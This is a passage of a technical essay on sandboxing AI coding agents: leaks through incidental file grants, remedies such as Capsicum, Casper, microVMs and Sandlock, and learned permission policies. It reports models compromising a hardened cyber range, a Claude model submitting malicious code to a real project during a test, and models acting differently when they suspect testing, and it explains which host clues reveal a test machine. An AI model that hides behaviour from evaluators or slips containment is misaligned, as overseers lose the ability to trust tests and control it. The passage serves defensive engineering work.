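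The clearest recent evidence of capability comes from the UK AI Security Institute (December 2026), in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks and defence. Zero Energy imitated a company's hardened network and had no planted way in. The institute reported that both OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every run they completed, and did original security research along the way. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

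The conditions favoured the models. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The test involved a whole network, so it does not measure how often a model would escape from a coding sandbox or how much it would gain from incidental permissions. It does show that a model can break into a hardened network that nobody is defending, so an operator should not assume that an agent will overlook a weakness just because it is obscure or takes several steps to exploit.

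An agent may also suspect that it is in a test. In July 2026, during another of the institute's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute reported that newer Claude models attacked less but more often said that they were in a test. This makes the drop in attacks harder to interpret, because a model might hold back only when it suspects a test.

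Incidental permissions could contribute to such suspicions by letting a model see that the clock is set to UTC, the host name was generated automatically and the home directory is almost empty, as they may be on a test machine. But a model could also suspect a test because the task seems artificial, and the link to host data remains plausible but unproven because counting the model's remarks about being tested does not show which clues mattered.

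Agents have one disadvantage compared with malware, which is that their tool calls leave a record. As Pirch and colleagues describe, the software that runs an agent adds the result of each tool call to a list of messages, which the model reads before its next step. An operator can save that list and see, for example, that the model looked up the host name or the user accounts. The record is incomplete, because a script can read many files and print one line. It helps most when the operator also logs which files the commands open.

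### When small leaks matter

In most default configurations of coding agents, there is little reason to worry about leaking the time zone, because the agent can also read the user's private keys. The blog Arrange Act Assert points out that a process with access to credentials and the network can do serious harm without permission to write anything. Hiding `/etc/localtime` from a command that can read the whole disk would be wasted effort, since the command already has everything the incidental file grants would reveal, along with far more valuable data.

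Vendors' security claims also depend on this combination of file and network access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* presented the sandbox as a way to stop a compromised agent from stealing SSH keys. Under the default policy, a command can still read those keys, so only the network rules prevent it from sending them elsewhere. Anthropic's documentation warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data be sent out of the sandbox. A user who allows such a domain while the keys remain readable loses much of the protection.

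The objection is weaker once an operator restricts file access. Under Agent Safehouse's default policy, a program can't read the private keys, but the network is open, so it can easily send out whatever it learns from the remaining grants, including the names of internal servers. A Codex profile that allows access only to the project and `:minimal`, and blocks the network, is much stricter. Under that profile, incidental permissions account for most of what a command can learn about the host, though the command has fewer ways to send the information out.

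The objection also assumes that the harm is data theft, but an agent can do harm without sending anything out, for example by behaving differently on one company's computers or whenever it suspects a test. Broad file access may matter little on a machine built for evaluating models, since it should contain no personal files or real credentials. The host name, time zone and kernel status files could still help an agent tell that machine from a real user's computer, and blocking access to the home directory would not hide them.

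## Ways to reduce what a grant reveals, and their costs

An operator who cannot delete an incidental permission can often reduce what it reveals. The program that prints today's date in the user's language is a good test because it needs some information about the user. The table shows what information it could still obtain on a computer in Auckland under each of seven remedies.

| Remedy | What the date program can still learn |
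| --- | --- |
| Build the library code into the program | The time zone, the language and whatever the kernel reveals |
| Load the data, then confine the program | The time zone and language it loaded, but few other facts |
| Ask a trusted helper for the date | The language and local date, and the offset from UTC if it can keep asking |
| Supply a false time zone, such as UTC | The language, but the date is wrong for half of each winter day |
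| Supply only the current offset from UTC | The language and a band of possible countries |
| Run it in a separate virtual machine | The guest's time zone and language, and some activity on shared hardware |
| Block every way out except the printed line | Everything it could learn before, though it cannot easily send it |

Removing the need for a grant is the cleanest remedy, since it leaves no rule to enforce. But usually only the program's developer can do this, and it has drawbacks. For example, a developer who builds the library code into the date program has to rebuild the program whenever someone fixes a bug in that code, whereas one update to a shared library fixes every program that uses it.

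### Loading data before confinement

A program can also read what it needs and then give up the right to read more. *Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) describes a sandbox framework for FreeBSD that works this way. A process enters "capability mode" and cannot leave it. From then on it cannot open files by their ordinary paths and can only use the handles it already has, although a handle to a directory also lets it open the files inside.

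Capsicum blocks paths in the one kernel function that handles every path lookup, so a confined program cannot use `stat` to test whether a file exists elsewhere on the disk. Landlock still has no equivalent check. Capsicum also left only about 30 of FreeBSD's roughly 3,000 system parameters available in capability mode.

It is hard to work out what a program must load before it is confined. Watson and colleagues confined tcpdump, a tool that prints network traffic, with a two-line change, but it then stopped looking up host names. The standard library read the resolver file only at the first lookup, after the program had lost access to it. The team switched to a resolver that passes lookups to a local service. They noted that many libraries delay loading data until they need it so that programs start faster.

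FreeBSD now supplies functions for common cases. According to *CAPSICUM_HELPERS(3)*, one loads all the time zone data that the local time functions need, and another loads translated error messages. The date program would call the time zone function, load its month names and then enter capability mode.

A program that confines itself may still hold more handles than its developer realises. Watson and colleagues found that the confined part of FreeBSD's program for obtaining a network address could still write arbitrary log messages and change the database of address leases. A developer can avoid leftover handles by moving the risky code into a fresh process, but this takes more work. Doing this for the compression tool gzip added 409 lines, about 16% of the source code, and 2.4 milliseconds per run. The new version at first seemed faster than the original because the compression level was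 not reaching the sandboxed process.

Early loading also requires trusting the program, because a hostile one can read anything before it confines itself. An operator cannot load the data for the program, since starting a new program replaces what is in memory. Early loading is therefore a poor fit for an AI agent that constantly starts new commands.

### Asking a trusted helper

A helper outside the sandbox can look up a fact and return only the part the program needs. FreeBSD's version is Casper, and *LIBCASPER(3)* lists its services, including ones for looking up host names, user accounts and system parameters. A program can limit each service before handling untrusted data.

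An example in *CAP_PWD (3)* (Zaborski, 2020) limits the account service to one function, one field and one user. The program can then learn only the login name of user number 1 from the account database. By contrast, OpenBSD's `getpw` promise lets a program look up any account.

None of the services on FreeBSD's list returns the date, so a developer would have to write one that does. The service could return a finished line of text without the time zone. But a program that can also read the clock in UTC could call the service repeatedly until the local date changes, then work out the offset from the time of the change. Limiting the service to one answer per run would not prevent this if the program runs every few minutes.

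The operator also has to trust the helper to enforce its limits. FreeBSD's *Incorrect libcap_net limitation list manipulation* (2026) describes a flaw in Casper's network service. A program should only be able to narrow its limits, but the service treated a missing entry in a new set of limits as permission for anything. The flaw affected every supported version of FreeBSD, but no program in the base system. FreeBSD fixed it in May 2026, having already announced a fix to the same service in a 2023 advisory of the same title.

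### False and coarser values

An operator can give the program a made-up value in place of the host's real one. This works best when the value does not affect the result. For instance, the date program never needs the host name, so a false one doesn't change its output, but a false time zone can make the date wrong.

False values also have to be consistent with each other. If the host name suggests an office laptop but the list of accounts is empty, a program that compares them may detect that someone has faked its environment.

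A sandbox can reveal less by reporting a coarser but still true value, such as the current UTC offset instead of the time zone's name. This helps some users much more than others. Suppose one machine in 1,024 uses Oslo's time zone and one in 16 has the same offset. The name gives 10 bits of information about the machine, and the offset gives only 4. If Auckland's time zone is equally rare but one machine in 512 has its offset, the information falls only from 10 bits to 9, because few machines in other time zones share that offset.

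Making the value any coarser would cause errors. India is five and a half hours ahead of UTC, so rounding its offset to a whole hour would give the wrong date for half an hour each day. Shortening the language setting from `en_NZ` to plain English hides the country, but the program may then write the month before the day, as Americans do. Rounding works better for numbers that a program only displays, such as the data-usage counters that Zhou and colleagues studied.

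### Separate kernels

Most of the leaks through runtime and status files disappear if the program runs on a different kernel with its own files. This can be gVisor's substitute kernel or a complete guest kernel in a very small virtual machine, or microVM, started with Amazon's Firecracker.

gVisor has to reproduce Linux's behaviour closely enough for existing software to run, which is a large task. The gVisor project's blog describes running the same tests under gVisor and runc, the ordinary container runtime. The tests covered hundreds of thousands of real project instances in more than a dozen programming languages. There were too many differences for people to examine, so the developers used AI coding agents to help sort them. Firecracker avoids much of this problem by running a real Linux kernel, but it needs access to the processor's virtualization features, which not every rented server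 provides.

A separate kernel does not hide facts that the task requires. The operator must set the guest to Auckland time for the date to be right, and to the user's language for the user to understand its output. Sharing hardware also leaves some side channels open. Abudraham and colleagues could detect one virtual machine's recent file reads from another when the host cached their storage.

### Limiting the way out

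The information a program obtains matters less if the program cannot send it anywhere. The date program needs no network, so the printed line is its only intended output. Lampson suggested a strict format for a service's bill, which also works here. A filter that accepts any real date in a given century allows 36,525 possible lines, so each line could carry up to log₂ 36,525, or about 15 bits. A program that used this capacity would print wrong dates, which the user might notice. If it could choose between "5 December" and "05 December", it could send one bit with a correct date, so the filter should accept only one of these formats.

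Even a perfect filter leaves covert channels open, such as Lampson's load example, and it doesn't stop a program from acting on what it learns. A coding agent is harder to contain than the date program because it normally needs the network to reach its model and download packages.

### Sandlock

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a Linux sandbox for AI agents that combines several of these remedies without needing administrator rights. The sandbox is an open-source project of Multikernel Technologies, where Wang works.

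Some of Sandlock's rules can be decided before a command starts, such as which directories it may read and which system calls it may never make. Sandlock has the kernel enforce these through Landlock and seccomp, which adds almost no delay. Other rules depend on what the command does, such as which server it contacts. For these, the kernel pauses the system call and refers it to a supervisor outside the sandbox.

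When a command tries to connect to a server, the supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and makes the connection itself, so the command cannot swap the address after the check. Landlock enforces the rules for file paths, because the kernel would read a path again after the supervisor checked it, and the command could swap the path in between.

The supervisor also tracks how much memory a command requests, and can give the command a substitute for `/proc/meminfo`, the file that normally describes the whole machine's memory. Comments in Sandlock's source code list other substitutes, including ones for the processor, the mounted file systems and the host name. The sandbox can also freeze the clock at a chosen date, which helps developers who want identical results from every build but would stop the `date` program from showing the current time.

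These substitutes cover only some of the incidental permissions in a typical policy. Many examples in Sandlock's documentation let a command read all of `/etc`, which normally holds the time zone, the account list and the resolver settings. Sandlock replaces the hosts file only if a network rule names a specific host, so a command whose rules contain only numeric addresses or ports sees the real file. The paper's list of intercepted system calls omits `stat`, which Landlock cannot restrict, so a command can probably still check whether a file exists at any path on the disk.

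Sandlock can restrict outgoing traffic more precisely than a list of allowed servers can, for example by allowing only one kind of web request to one part of a site. To let Sandlock decrypt and inspect encrypted requests, the command must trust a certificate from the sandbox. In a local test, checking each message raised the median round trip from 20 to 55 microseconds, which hardly matters for a call to a language model.

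An operator can also split a task into stages with different permissions. One stage might read private data without network access, and the next might use the network but receive only what the first passes on. Wang and Zheng warn that a compromised first stage can still choose what to pass on, so the split reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it.

In the paper's small set of tests, Sandlock behaved correctly in all ten checks of its rules, and the Redis database ran at almost its normal speed. The checks show that Sandlock blocks what its policy forbids, but they do not measure what a command can infer from the access the policy allows. The threat model excludes side channels and kernel vulnerabilities, so the page cache and disk delays could still carry information between a sandboxed command and other programs.

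Its main advantage is speed. The table gives the paper's approximate start-up times and the total delay for an agent that runs 50 commands, each in a new sandbox.

| Sandbox | Start-up time | Delay for 50 commands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sandlock | 6 ms | 0.3 seconds |
| Firejail or bubblewrap | 30 ms | 1.5 seconds |
| Firecracker | 100 ms | 5 seconds |
| gVisor | 200 ms | 10 seconds |
| Docker without root privileges | 300 ms | 15 seconds |

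The exact ratios are uncertain. Wang and Zheng describe start-up tests only for Sandlock, Docker with root privileges and an unsandboxed command, and the project's documentation gives about 200 milliseconds for a container. The comparison also assumes a new sandbox for every command. An operator who runs the whole session in one Firecracker machine waits about 100 milliseconds only once, but each of the 50 commands can then read whatever earlier ones left behind.

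### Policies learned by recording a program

All of these remedies require someone to know which grants a program needs. One way to find out is to run the program, record its requests and allow only those. In *Mining Sandboxes for Linux Containers*, Wan, Lo and colleagues (2017) tried this with eight popular containers. Each needed between 66 and 105 system calls, whereas Docker's default policy allowed more than 300. The lists of recorded calls stopped growing within two minutes, and the resulting policies caused no failures in 30 typical uses.

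Nine of the 30 uses in that last test were Redis commands that the researchers had already run while recording. The result therefore shows that the policies allow repeated behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that they allow new behaviour.

A recording can include more system calls than the program needs. Wan and colleagues also recorded a container that only prints a greeting, and Docker's start-up code made 22 of the 24 system calls on its list. The policy had to allow those 22 because Docker applies it before the start-up code finishes. *From Hypervisor to Container* describes SPEAKER, a tool that addresses this with separate policies for start-up and normal running. For containers that store data, it removed more than half of the system calls.

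A recording also includes requests that the program makes but does not need. The date program's loader looks for libraries in directories that do not exist, and a recorder would list every attempt. To minimise the policy, a developer can remove one entry, run the program again and restore the entry only if the result is wrong. A list of 80 entries needs at least 80 runs. The final policy can depend on the order in which the developer tests the entries, because a program may have two ways to get the same fact and need only one.

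Minimising a grant by removing permissions one at a time is only as reliable as the test after each removal. Suppose a developer in London removes access to `/etc/localtime` in January, when local time is the same as UTC. The program's output doesn't change, so the developer leaves the permission out. In summer, the program prints yesterday's date for an hour after midnight.

**Incomplete recordings.** *BEACON* (Kang, Marin and colleagues, 2025) ran 15 popular containers under different settings and workloads and found 16.5% more system calls on average. Redis, for example, needed two more calls when Docker added a small process to manage the container, and would not start without them. It needed others, including `fsync`, when it began saving data. A policy that omits `fsync` could therefore stop a database from saving its data to disk, but allowing the call leaks information through its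 timing.

Analysing the code without running it has the opposite weakness of including calls that the program could make but never does. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) proposes analysing the code first and then running the program to check the doubtful calls. The survey *From Hypervisor to Container* reports that another combined tool, Prof-gen, produced policies 20.2% more compact than those of Confine, which only analyses code. It still describes making policies strict without breaking programs as an open problem.

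These evaluations mostly count system calls and known vulnerabilities, so they are useful for judging the risk of escape but not of disclosure. A program uses the same calls to read a time zone file as to read a private key, so a policy could remove two thirds of the system calls without reducing what the program can learn about the host.

A learned policy also cannot detect misuse of the permissions it allows. Handrick, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up*, studied a method that records an Android app's sensitive requests and flags a modified copy if it makes any new ones. The method's F1 score for detecting malware was 0.89 on 102 pairs of apps but only 0.54 on 4,076 pairs. It missed 1,170 of 1,337 samples from one family of advertising malware because testing revealed no sensitive requests that the original apps had not also made.

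An agent's needs are even harder to record, because its next task may be unlike any earlier one. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) learned policies from 60 ordinary runs of each of two AI applications. In tests, the policies wrongly refused 8 of 80 legitimate runs and missed 2 of 20 violations. Policies learned from only ten runs accepted almost any input.

Such a rule can easily become too broad. The paper's example policy is meant to limit an agent to text files in two folders, but the last part of the printed pattern matches any text file whose path has no spaces. Even a perfect pattern would describe only past tasks. *ActPlane* (2026), a study of instruction files for coding agents in 64 software projects, found that 74% of statements depended on context that nobody could define in advance.

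### Narrow grants or a machine with nothing worth learning

Narrow grants work well for a program with a fixed task, especially if its developer writes them. Salaün argues that policies were too broad because people wrote them separately from the programs, and that Landlock lets developers maintain both together. The date program's developer knows the program needs one time zone and one language, and can update the policy when the code changes. Running such a program in a virtual machine would add a second operating system to protect very little.

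The case is weaker for programs whose behavior nobody can predict. Every new kernel file or system call may reveal something that an existing policy does not cover, as `cachestat` did. A separate virtual machine protects against many such leaks before anyone discovers them, because the new file describes a guest that contains nothing private. Wang and Zheng designed Sandlock to avoid the overhead of virtual machines, but they still write that for hostile programs from different customers "a microVM remains the right answer".

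A coding agent in an empty virtual machine still needs the project, and a Git project normally contains its developers' names and email addresses. Git also stores the author's offset from UTC with each commit, so the project can reveal the user's time zone even if the operator sets the guest's clock to UTC and chooses a neutral host name. Removing the project's history would prevent this, but the agent might need the history to find out when a bug appeared.

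For a coding agent that may be hostile, a separate machine is still the better starting point, because it keeps the most important private keys and unrelated files out of the agent's reach. The operator should then use narrow grants for whatever the task brings onto that machine, and restrict the network so that the agent cannot easily send this material elsewhere. Some work, such as testing a program with an attached device, has to happen on the user's own computer, where narrow grants may be the only practical choice.
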